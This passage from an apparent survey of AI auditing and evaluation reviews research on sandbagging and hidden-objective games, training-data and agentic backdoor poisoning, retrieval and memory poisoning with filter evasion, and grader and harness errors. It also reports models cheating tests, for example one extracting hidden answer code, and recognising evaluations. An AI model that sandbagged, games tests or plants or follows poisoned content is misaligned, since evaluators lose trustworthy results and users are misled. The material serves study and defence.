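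Access to a model's internals helped less consistently. On the AuditBench models that were easiest to audit, five tools that use internals raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained more strongly against confessing, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the same tools than with chat alone. In the sandbagging game, the testers' measurements of internal activity correctly indicated deception in Cedar, but they also gave false alarms on other models. The testers had no way to check the measurements and did not trust them, so the access was of little use.

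The introspection adapter's results are similarly mixed. Shenoy and colleagues report a lead of six points over the next-best tool in their comparison, but the best figure in *AuditBench* is only a point below the adapter's. The adapter's reports on the March 2025 copy never included its main objective, although they listed many of the habits that followed from it. When the researchers applied the adapter to the two models from the sandbagging game, 33.0 per cent of its reports mentioned something like sandbagging, compared with 15.8 per cent of its reports on AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. The difference is a reason to investigate further, but the reports did not identify the tasks on which either model underperformed.

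Access to the training data may be the most valuable kind of access. Anthropic found that searching the training data and reading the model's internals were key to its agent's success in the hidden-objective game. But that model's training data included documents that explicitly described the reward models' errors. Training data rarely describes flaws that arise by accident, so the same search would probably be less useful on an ordinary model.

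*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) studied three families of models trained to keep a secret. It found that an auditor's success could be improved both by techniques that use a model's internals and by techniques that don't. Taken together, the results are stronger evidence for letting testers train a model than for giving them access to its internals alone.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

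A hit rate is useful to a developer only if planted faults are about as hard to find as accidental ones. They may be easier to find, because researchers usually add them at the end, in a short burst of training on one subject, which can leave recognisable traces inside the model. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether the timing matters by planting two behaviours. When they planted them after building the introspection adapter, the adapter reported them in 22 and 26 per cent of answers. When the behaviours were already in the base model from which they built the adapter, the figures fell to 8 and 10 per cent. Many accidental faults are presumably also in the base model before an adapter is built.

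Other planted faults may be harder to find than natural ones. In the sandbagging game, the red team trained its models specifically to fool the testers, which a developer would not do by accident. A model that chose to underperform might reveal this in its written reasoning, but Cedar had no such reasoning to find. However, Taylor and colleagues warn that the retraining that worked on Cedar might not work on natural sandbagging.

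The training can also damage a model in ways that mislead people testing tools on it, since the damage itself may make a tool fail. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published model organisms with a gentler method that installed the same hidden rules. The published versions scored about 14 per cent lower than the base model on conversation, and their reasoning was easy to tell apart from the base model's. Retraining repaired much of this damage. One tool for reading a model's internals improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

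AuditBench illustrates how large such effects can be. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on models that had learned the same 14 behaviours from example conversations and received the stronger training. Nobody knows which group is more like a model with a naturally occurring flaw, so a developer cannot treat either figure as the probability that its auditors would catch such a flaw.

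Testers in a game also know that there is something to find, so they can guess, and they keep looking when an auditor of an ordinary product might stop. AuditBench's agent has ten guesses and is not penalised for wrong ones. A person who knew the list of 14 behaviours and named ten at random would be right 71 per cent of the time without examining any model. The agent does not have the list, but a success still means only that the right answer was among its guesses.

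Testers who expect a flaw can also find one that is not there. In the sandbagging game, an honest model called Yew was a copy of the small, trusted model that the testers used for comparison, padded with extra layers that did nothing. The testers took it for a larger model, wondered why it performed so poorly and gave it a 95 per cent probability of sandbagging.

From 2020, the US intelligence community's research agency ran a programme on detecting planted backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. According to Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, models nobody had sabotaged often developed similar weaknesses by learning misleading shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. A detector that flags such a model has arguably found a real fault, but a scoring system based on planted faults would count the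 flag as a false alarm.

The best check is to try the same methods on flaws that nobody planted. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using censored Chinese models for this. Kane and colleagues used Qwen3.6, which sometimes falsely claims to have run code. An earlier search had found prompts that trigger this behaviour, but none that make the model respond with angry outbursts or recommend hard drugs. When training could change only 5 per cent of the trainable weights, false claims about code reached 64 per cent of the level that unrestricted training produced, while the other two behaviours reached 0 per cent of theirs.

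This suggests that a method developed on planted faults can work on natural ones, but Kane and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for and had written examples of it. Anthropic's red-teaming agent had neither advantage when it examined Claude Opus 4 before release. It found several unexpected behaviours, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

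## Tests of written rules, training data and retrieval stores

When auditors find a fault in a model's behaviour, the cause may be in text the model learned from or consults. The developer's rules may contradict each other, an outsider may have tampered with the training data, or the document store may contain a withdrawn guideline. Testers can examine each of these sources directly, and one fault in a source may explain many bad answers.

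### Written rules that conflict

Developers set out how their models should behave in long documents called model specifications or constitutions, which they use to train and grade the models. Rules that are each sensible can conflict. Suppose one of the health company's rules requires the assistant to keep a teenager's messages private from the parent who holds the account, and another requires it to alert the account holder to any overdose. These rules conflict only when a teenager reports an overdose.

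Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. The team included researchers from the AI companies Anthropic and Thinking Machines. They started with 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. One request asks for a story that makes shoplifting by 14-year-olds exciting and leaves out any moral lesson. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user already favoured one side. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which they selected a varied set of 300,000.

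Twelve models from four companies answered. A grading model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). If $r_i^{v}$ is model $i$'s score on value $v$, the disagreement on a scenario is the larger of two standard deviations:

$$D = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \text{SD}\big(r_1^{v}, \dots, r_{12}^{v}\big).$$

If half the models score 6 and the other half score 3, $D$ is 1.5, the researchers' threshold for high disagreement. More than 220,000 scenarios caused significant disagreement between at least two models, and more than 70,000 caused disagreement among most of them.

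The researchers checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published Model Spec to link disagreement between models to faults in the rules. Three models acted as judges, including OpenAI's o3, which was also one of the five under test. The judges found a problem with all five answers in 0.7 per cent of the scenarios where the models disagreed least and 9.7 per cent of those where they disagreed most. When models give very different answers and none is acceptable, the rules may not allow an acceptable one. In some of these cases, refusing a request broke the rule to assume good intentions, while answering it broke a safety rule.

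Disagreement between models can point to a problem in the rules but doesn't prove one. Even in the most divisive group, at least one answer passed in about 90 per cent of scenarios, so it was usually possible to follow the rules. Models may disagree because they differ in training or ability, and the twelve models did not share one set of rules. Models can also agree where the rules conflict. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues thought contrary to the Model Spec's rules on presenting any point of view. The judges also disagreed with one another, with an agreement score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers treat these disagreements as further signs of unclear wording, but they also make the 9.7 per cent figure less certain.

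Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) took a more direct approach in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* by examining the rules themselves. They divided the August 2026 Model Spec into 405 rules and sorted these into 32 groups of related rules. The rules in each group had equal authority, since a higher-ranking rule overrides a lower one. For each suspected conflict, a language model had to describe a situation in which both rules apply, argue that no answer could satisfy both, and show that no exception or example elsewhere resolves the conflict.

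The search cost $56 and produced 13 candidate conflicts. Two reviewers confirmed five of them. In one, a developer wants only a translation of "Canberra is the capital of New Zealand" for automatic processing. One rule forbids comments on such output, and another requires the assistant to point out false premises. OpenAI responded positively to the report and began internal discussions. When the researchers dropped the demand for proof, the same model reported 221 conflicts, but only three were valid. When they gave it the whole document at once, it found no valid conflicts.

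One of the five confirmed conflicts is doubtful. In it, a parent whose conduct endangers a child asks to be reassured that they are a good parent. One rule permits but does not require polite reassurance, and another forbids flattery, so an assistant can follow both by withholding the reassurance. The number of missed conflicts is unknown. Planting contradictions in a copy of the rules would provide an estimate, as planted flaws do for models.

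The two approaches can work together. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between models from different vendors to direct reviewers to unclear sections of the rules, and regenerates the test suite whenever the rules change. This keeps the tests current, but any mistake in the rules passes into the tests.

### Poisoned training data

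Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. *Data poisoning* means adding text to the training data to change what a model does. Researchers study it by training models on data that contains a known poison and comparing the models' behaviour with and without a trigger, such as a particular phrase.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of data poisoning on 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise models of every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training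 data. One hundred documents were too few. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison.

The planted behaviour was very narrow. The models wrote gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it in raw models, before the further training that produces an assistant. They did not test whether it would survive that training. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one kind of nuisance in raw models of modest size, and gives little indication of how many it would take to make a commercial assistant dangerous.

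Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training of Llama 3.1 8B so that it would answer harmful requests after a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again this mattered far less than the number of poisoned examples. But an attacker would need access to data that developers usually collect privately.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the training that follows pretraining. They poisoned the web text used to pretrain models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then trained each on clean data to act as an agent that runs commands on a user's computer. The poison was meant to make the agent run an attacker's command when it encountered a trigger. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's file names, the largest agent issued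 the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 per cent of test requests. The figure was 10.5 per cent with a rare trigger that an attacker would have to place where the agent would encounter it.

The 92.7 per cent success rate may overstate the attack's reliability because it allows 32 attempts, and an average success rate of only 8 per cent per attempt could produce it. The attack also used far more documents, about 500,000, or one thousandth of the training text. With 2,500 documents, the rare trigger still worked on 1.4 per cent of requests, but that result comes from a single training run.

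Larger models were more vulnerable in this experiment. With the naturally occurring trigger, the rate rose from 13.1 per cent for the smallest agent to 92.7 per cent for the largest. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the reverse for a different kind of poison, planted in public web discussions to make models prefer one name over another. Later training on clean instructions left about 40 per cent of the effect in a model with 65 million parameters, but less than 15 per cent in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion. The first experiment planted a response to a trigger and the second a general preference, which may explain the difference. Both used models far smaller than commercial ones, so neither trend can safely be extended to them.

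Ordinary release tests are unlikely to reveal poisoning that needs a trigger. Hu and colleagues' poisoned agents never issued the command tied to the trigger in response to a standard set of ordinary requests. After the first stage of training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5 per cent on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3 per cent for the clean one. The researchers recommend using data from known sources and checking an agent's commands before they run.

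### Retrieval stores that mislead without an attacker

A system that uses retrieval compares the user's question with the passages in its store and gives the closest few to the model, which writes an answer from them. This process can fail even if nobody has tampered with the store. *RAG-TESTER* (2026) describes a tool that generated documents and questions, ran 72,000 tests on 24 combinations of models and retrieval software, and flagged 21,633 failures. Its automated judge was correct on 80.6 per cent of the failures it flagged, which suggests about 17,400 were real. Real PDF files exposed substantially more failures than generated documents did, so a developer who tests only with generated documents will probably miss some.

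*When Knowledge Changes* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) tests how such systems respond when their documents change. It uses *metamorphic testing*, which checks whether two answers are related as they should be, without needing an answer key. If someone updates a dose limit, the assistant's answer should change to match. If someone deletes the only relevant guideline, the assistant should say it does not know. If someone adds a contradictory document, the assistant should point out the conflict, and if the added document is irrelevant, the answer should not change.

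The researchers applied 11 kinds of change to five collections of documents, some to the store and some to the passages the model had already received. Across more than 28,000 altered versions, the systems broke the expected relation in 4.9 to 10.2 per cent of cases, depending on the collection. Changes to the store exposed largely different faults from changes to the passages, so a team that edits only the retrieved passages will miss problems in the store. Three repairs (retrieving more passages, using a stronger model and having a model reorder the passages) together fixed 43.1 per cent of the faults the researchers tried to repair, but only 10.2 per cent on one collection.

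### Planted passages and the filters against them

An attacker can also put false passages into a store. In an early demonstration, *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) added five passages for each target question to a store of 2,681,468 texts, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97 per cent of those questions. The size of the store offered little protection because the model reads only the few passages retrieved for it. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that the attack works only when the planted passages outnumber the correct ones among those few. Later attacks have needed only one passage per question.

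The main published defence is a filter that examines each retrieved passage before the model reads it. Many such filters score nearly perfectly, but *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 published evaluations and found that the tests were often too easy. In eight evaluations, the planted passages all shared a giveaway in their wording, and in five more they differed from clean passages in length or repetition. A filter could pass these tests by recognising these differences without detecting false content.

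The researchers then removed the giveaway from the *PoisonedRAG* passages. The retrieval software still selected 93 per cent of them for their target questions, and the share missed by a filter called RAGuard rose from 19.1 to 76.3 per cent. Kumar and Sahaym had rebuilt the filter themselves, so the original might perform somewhat differently. After a similar change to planted medical passages, part of another defence, TrustRAG, missed 82.7 per cent of them, up from none.

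AUROC, a common summary score, can hide such a collapse. It is the probability that a filter rates a random planted passage as more suspicious than a random clean one. It measures how well the filter ranks passages, but a working filter also needs a threshold above which it blocks them. Kumar and Sahaym's own filter kept an AUROC of 0.953 on the altered medical passages but missed 98.6 per cent of them at its usual threshold. Resetting the threshold to block 5 per cent of clean passages reduced the misses to 32.1 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know the miss rate and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use. Twelve of the 21 evaluations did not report this false-alarm rate.

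### False memories

An agent's memory is a store that the agent or an attached program writes to. A malicious web page or document can cause either one to record something false about the user. This does harm only if the system stores the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and acts on it. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) measured these steps separately for six models. The table gives the results for false memories meant to change an agent's actions, where a separate program manages the memory and the later task is related to the false memory. The last column is the product of the other three.

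| Model | Stored | Retrieved, if stored | Acted on, if retrieved | All three steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 50% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | 63% |

The researchers' own end-to-end estimates are similar, ranging from 3 to 66 per cent. For unrelated tasks, no model's rate exceeded 5 per cent. Most of the difference between models arises when the system selects what to store. Once Claude was shown a false memory, it still acted on it 60 per cent of the time.

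The same attacks succeeded more often when the model managed its own memory, and GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs in that setup. The researchers also tried 25 attacks on the public versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that the problem exists in real products but does not measure how common it is.

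The defences worked unevenly. The researchers gave the models automatically refined instructions not to store memories from outside documents. For preferences and beliefs, this reduced the storage rate in Kimi-K2.6 from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent, but an attack adapted to the defence raised it to 64.6 per cent. Claude and Gemini stored nothing under either attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory. It also describes how saving and retrieving more helps an agent with long tasks but gives attackers more opportunities.

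In *MemPoison* (2026), ten undefended agents answered 91 to 97 per cent of questions correctly with clean memories. Poisoned memories shifted 55 to 67 per cent of their answers towards the attacker's target. Such rates can depend heavily on the set-up. Pulipaka and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 stored fewer false memories when they ran it with a Claude-style or Gemini-style memory set-up. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that the researchers who reported that an earlier attack stored over 95 per cent of its false memories had tested it largely in idealised or controlled settings.

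Companies already use a mild form of this attack for advertising. Microsoft (2026) found web pages whose "Summarize with AI" buttons carry hidden instructions to remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries.

### What to check when a document changes

A new guideline at the health company sets off the retest cycle described earlier. A continuous programme also checks the guideline's source, author and date, whether it contradicts existing entries, and how it changes the answers to a fixed set of questions.

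Checks on source, author and date are sensible, but most have been recommended but not tested. Hu and colleagues recommend favouring trusted sources of training data, but did not measure how much poisoned data this would stop. For retrieval stores, Kumar and Sahaym assume that an attacker can write anything in a document, including its stated author. The health company should therefore rely on its own record of who uploaded the file and confirm the date with the body that issued the guideline. *RAGOps* (2025), a guide to running retrieval systems, recommends removing deleted and outdated material from the index. Kim and colleagues found that systems can mishandle changed or conflicting documents, which is a reason to check dates, but they did not test whether date checks prevent these errors.

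Metamorphic tests find systems that mishandle contradictions, but automatically rejecting contradictory documents can remove too many clean ones. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a filter that looked for contradictions among retrieved passages blocked 42 per cent of clean passages. The filter ran on passages retrieved for a question, so a check on new documents might do better. Until someone tests that, a pharmacist should decide which of two conflicting guidelines is right.

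The test with the most direct evidence is comparing answers before and after a change. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded a retrieval store from one part of a web collection to all seven, keeping the model, instructions and retrieval method the same. They asked 400 questions twice with each store. Answers disagreed 21.1 per cent of the time between stores and 10.9 per cent of the time within the same store. The expansion therefore accounted for about 10 percentage points of the disagreement, and without the repeat runs its effect would have looked about twice as large.

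Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because many improvements and errors cancelled out. On 40 of the 400 questions, the system gave one consistent answer with the small store and a different consistent answer with the large one. On a second set of 200 questions, this happened five times. These figures come from adding general web text, so replacing a medical guideline could have a much larger or smaller effect. The method detects changed answers but doesn't show whether they are better, so somebody has to read them.

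*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of questions after every major update to the documents. Ning and Li's experiment supports this, provided the company asks each question more than once and checks individual answers as well as the total score. A fixed set may contain nothing about a newly added subject, so *RAGOps* recommends extending the test questions before adding the documents.

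## Errors in graders, harnesses and test conditions

Errors can come from the person or program that judges a model's answers, the software that runs the model, or the conditions of the test. Some make a model look safer or less capable than it is, and others do the reverse. A developer who knows only the final score cannot tell which way to correct it.

### Graders that disagree about the same answers

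Wan and colleagues tested eight graders on the same 2,080 answers, which came from putting AdvBench's 520 requests to two small Llama models under two kinds of attack. One grader searched for refusal phrases, three were classifiers (models trained to sort text into categories), and four were GPT-4o with different instructions. One of the researchers also labelled the 1,040 answers to the weaker attack by hand and found that the attack had succeeded in 48 of them (4.6 per cent).

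All eight graders agreed on 928 of those 1,040 answers, or 89 per cent, and they rejected nearly all of those 928. But they disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes. The table compares four of the graders with the human labels.

| Grader | Successes missed (of 48) | False alarms (of 992) | Measured success rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Search for refusal phrases | 7 | 27 | 6.5% |
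| Llama Guard 3 | 3 | 20 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench classifier | 21 | 6 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 35 | 45 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation's flag rate is the closest to the human rate, but only 13 of its 58 flags were correct. The rates are close because it had nearly as many false alarms as misses. Validating a grader therefore requires comparing its verdicts with a person's on each answer, because matching totals are very little evidence of accuracy.

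These errors can also change which model looks safer. According to the human labels, the attack worked about equally well on Llama 2 (4.2 per cent) and Llama 3 (5.0 per cent). The HarmBench classifier put the rates at 4.4 and 1.9 per cent, largely because it missed 14 cases in which Llama 3 had written misinformation such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, the least accurate grader, put them at 3.5 and 7.7 per cent, after flagging 32 of Llama 3's refusals as harmful. Only OpenAI Moderation's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The graders were more reliable when the difference was large. All eight put the stronger attack's success rate at least 58 percentage points above the weaker one's.

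The score threshold for success can matter as much as the grader. Under one set of instructions, GPT-4o scored harm from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 per cent when scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3 per cent when only 5s did.

Graders sometimes disagree because they define a successful attack differently. When Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates, two classifiers flagged it as violent and another treated it as parody. Whether the story counts as a success depends on whether testers are measuring compliance or potential harm. Researchers often leave this open. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. One person wrote the labelling rules for the experiment and assigned the human labels, so the counts of misses and false alarms would change somewhat with another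 annotator.

### Why rare harms produce false alarms

Suppose the health company grades 1,000 answers from its assistant, of which 10 are dangerous. The grader flags 95 per cent of dangerous answers (its *sensitivity*) and passes 95 per cent of safe ones (its *specificity*). On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 dangerous answers and 49.5 of the 990 safe ones, so about 50 of its 59 flags are false alarms.

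This assistant just meets the company's 99 per cent standard for release, but its measured score is 94.1 per cent. Even a perfect assistant would score about 95 per cent, so no improvement to the assistant could get it through the test.

The same grader errs in the other direction when harm is common. If 900 of the 1,000 answers were dangerous, it would flag about 860. Writing $p$ for the true rate of harm, $m$ for the measured rate, $s$ for sensitivity and $c$ for specificity,

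$$m = sp + (1-c)(1-p) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{m + c - 1}{s + c - 1}.$$

With $m$ = 0.059 and both accuracies at 0.95, the formula gives the true rate of 1 per cent. However, when harm is rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the grader's specificity were really 96 per cent, the same 59 flags would imply about 21 dangerous answers instead of 10.

Reading all 59 flagged answers is more reliable and, at this scale, takes little work. It removes the false alarms but cannot recover a dangerous answer that the grader passed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*, guidance from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking an automated grader against human judgements on a representative sample. That works well for estimating specificity, but a representative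 sample of 100 answers from this assistant would contain about one dangerous answer, far too few to estimate sensitivity. The company would also need a set of answers that pharmacists already know to be dangerous, to test the grader the way a positive control tests a red team.

### Harnesses and budgets that hold a model back

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026), which advises outside assessors, treats the harness as part of the result. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's cyber ranges, simulated networks for an agent to attack, when the harness used *compaction*. Compaction condenses earlier work so that a long task still fits within what the model can read at once. An assessor whose harness lacked it would have underestimated the model.

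Testers usually cap how many tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) an agent may use, and this cap can have a similar effect. According to OpenAI, raising the cap from 10 million to 100 million tokens on UK AISI's cyber ranges improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the higher cap. A score from a test capped this way is a lower bound on what the model can do.

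UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that testing models with a low token cap can underestimate both their capabilities and their rate of improvement. It measures capability by *time horizon*, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best current models on cyber tasks, the horizon at 80 per cent reliability was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a cap cuts off the hardest ones first. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models also made better use of the extra tokens, and the trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at the higher cap.

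Larger token budgets raise scores on some tests but barely on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than published tests usually allow. Scores rose by an average of 11.9 percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and by 11.7 on FrontierMath, though the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gain was 0.3 points on both HealthBench, a medical test, and SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test for which the usual limit is already as high as 16 million tokens. Assessors therefore need to check whether a score is still rising at their token cap before they call it an underestimate.

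A harness can also make a model look more capable than it is. McFadyen and colleagues let models resubmit answers and counted the best attempt. On Humanity's Last Exam, retries added 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right. A patient who asks the medical assistant for a dose has no answer key, so a score obtained with feedback would overstate how useful the assistant is to that patient. Feedback is more realistic in a cyber test, because an attacker finds out whether an attempt to break into a computer worked.

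The right harness depends on the claim being tested. OpenAI recommends using the strongest credible set-up to measure the most a model can do, and the same tasks, scoring and budgets to compare models. A test of safeguards needs the tools a determined attacker would build. UK AISI built a custom harness to attack GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI acknowledges that simpler tests could have missed how severe the attack became. OpenAI also warns that an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate a problem. The warning is reasonable, but OpenAI's products look better under smaller budgets, so assessors should justify the budget by what real attackers can afford.

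Sometimes evaluators test the wrong system. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI's attack, but the institute could not verify the final safeguards because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider can also run a model in a degraded state, which lowers its scores for reasons unrelated to the model. The network advises assessors to compare early results with published scores and investigate any large gap.

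### Models that exploit the test

An agent can also get a high score by finding a loophole instead of doing the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the non-profit, which measures what AI agents can do, checks for this in its time-horizon tests. Each model attempts more than 100 software tasks, six times each. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. METR then fits a curve to the results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed half the time.

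The review can change the result substantially. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR excluded successes gained by exploiting the tests.

For GPT-5.6 Sol the problem was worse. METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate then depended almost entirely on how it scored such runs:

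| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which determine a high time horizon. METR considers none of the three estimates robust, and regards any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest estimate puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest.

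METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in capabilities. It also believes the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A lower detected cheating rate in the next model could therefore reflect better behaviour, clearer instructions or cheating that is harder to detect.

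### Models that recognise the test

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.5 for sandbagging before its release in April 2026. In one test, the model learned that a high score might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its deployment, which gave it a reason to score below 50 per cent. It answered 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly. But according to OpenAI's safety report, in 52 per cent of these samples the model's written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with 0 per cent in a condition that gave it no reason to underperform. The model probably recognised the test because of the supposed consequences of a high score.

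This weakens the result but does not make it worthless. Only 0.4 per cent of all the answers were wrong, so even if every wrong answer came from the 48 per cent of samples without clear signs of awareness, fewer than 1 per cent of those samples were wrong. The low error rate therefore does not depend on the samples with clear signs of awareness, though it could still depend on awareness that the model did not write down.

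Signs that models know they are being tested are becoming more common in Apollo Research's tests. Across the whole set of tests, 22.1 per cent of GPT-5.5's samples showed at least moderate signs, compared with 17.3 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7 per cent for an early version of GPT-5.3 Codex. *Scheming research*, Apollo's list of its assessments, reports that Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate Apollo had seen as of May 2026.

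*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognize tests by asking them directly whether each of 746 transcripts came from a test or from real use. The models' AUROC for ranking test transcripts above real ones ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is chance. In each family of commercial models, the newest did best.

Part of that success may come from the choice of transcripts. Chats made up 76 per cent of the test transcripts and 56 per cent of the real ones, so a model that labelled every chat a test and every agent session real would score 0.60. Li and colleagues also found that every judge rated real transcripts written by Claude models as more authentic, and that which model wrote a transcript explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. They corrected for some of this. Their results measure whether a model can recognise a test when asked,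 not whether it considers the possibility unprompted.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting experiments on how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found that adding thoughts about being tested to the reasoning of open models had little effect on their benchmark behaviour. Schoen and colleagues found that such reasoning made models take fewer covert actions, while Aranguri and Bloom found that it made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. The last two findings support the usual worry that a model looks safer in tests than in use. But a model may also behave worse in a simulation than it would with actual customers if it decides that nothing in the simulation is real.

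Developers usually report how often a model says it is being tested, which is only a lower bound on how often it is aware of being tested. In an experiment in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, training on documents about how tests work made models score as safer without the models mentioning that they were being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that rates of voiced awareness may be unreliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection in adversarial tests. In an amendment to Astra's safety report, OpenAI says that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider this absence alongside the findings on awareness.

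### Leaked and broken questions

If test questions or answers appear in a model's training data, or an agent can find them online, the score may partly measure what the model remembered or looked up. Leaked questions inflate capability scores, and leaked attacks make the model look safer than it is. A model that has memorised 20 of 100 questions and can solve 60 per cent of the others will score 68. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends keeping a large share of the questions private. A model that does much better on the public questions than on equally difficult private ones has probably seen some of them before.

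Broken questions usually lower scores, because no model can solve a task with a missing file or a wrong answer key. They can also raise scores if the task's files contain the solution. According to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR removed flawed tasks when it expanded its suite in 2026. Errors can also enter after grading. In March of that year, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical analysis.

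### What a reader needs in order to correct a result

OpenAI's playbook and the guidance from ISED and the International Network call for much the same information. The table lists that information, with some additions, and the error each item would help a reader correct.

| Error | Usual effect | What the report should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate grader | Rare harm looks too common, and common harm too rare | Definition of harm, grader's version, instructions and cutoff, and counts of misses and false alarms against human labels |
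| Weak harness or small budget | Abilities and attacks look too weak | Tools, safeguards, token limit and scores at several budgets |
| Unrealistic retries or feedback | Abilities look too strong | Number of attempts, feedback given and which attempt counted |
| Refusals in a capability test | Abilities look too weak | Number of refusals and how the assessor scored them |
| Exploited loopholes | Abilities look too strong | Number of affected runs and the result under each way of scoring them |
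| Evaluation awareness | Model often looks too safe | Rate of voiced awareness in each condition, and behaviour with and without it |
| Leaked questions | Model looks too able or too safe | Separate scores for public and private questions |
| Broken questions | Abilities usually look too weak | Questions removed, reasons and recalculated scores |

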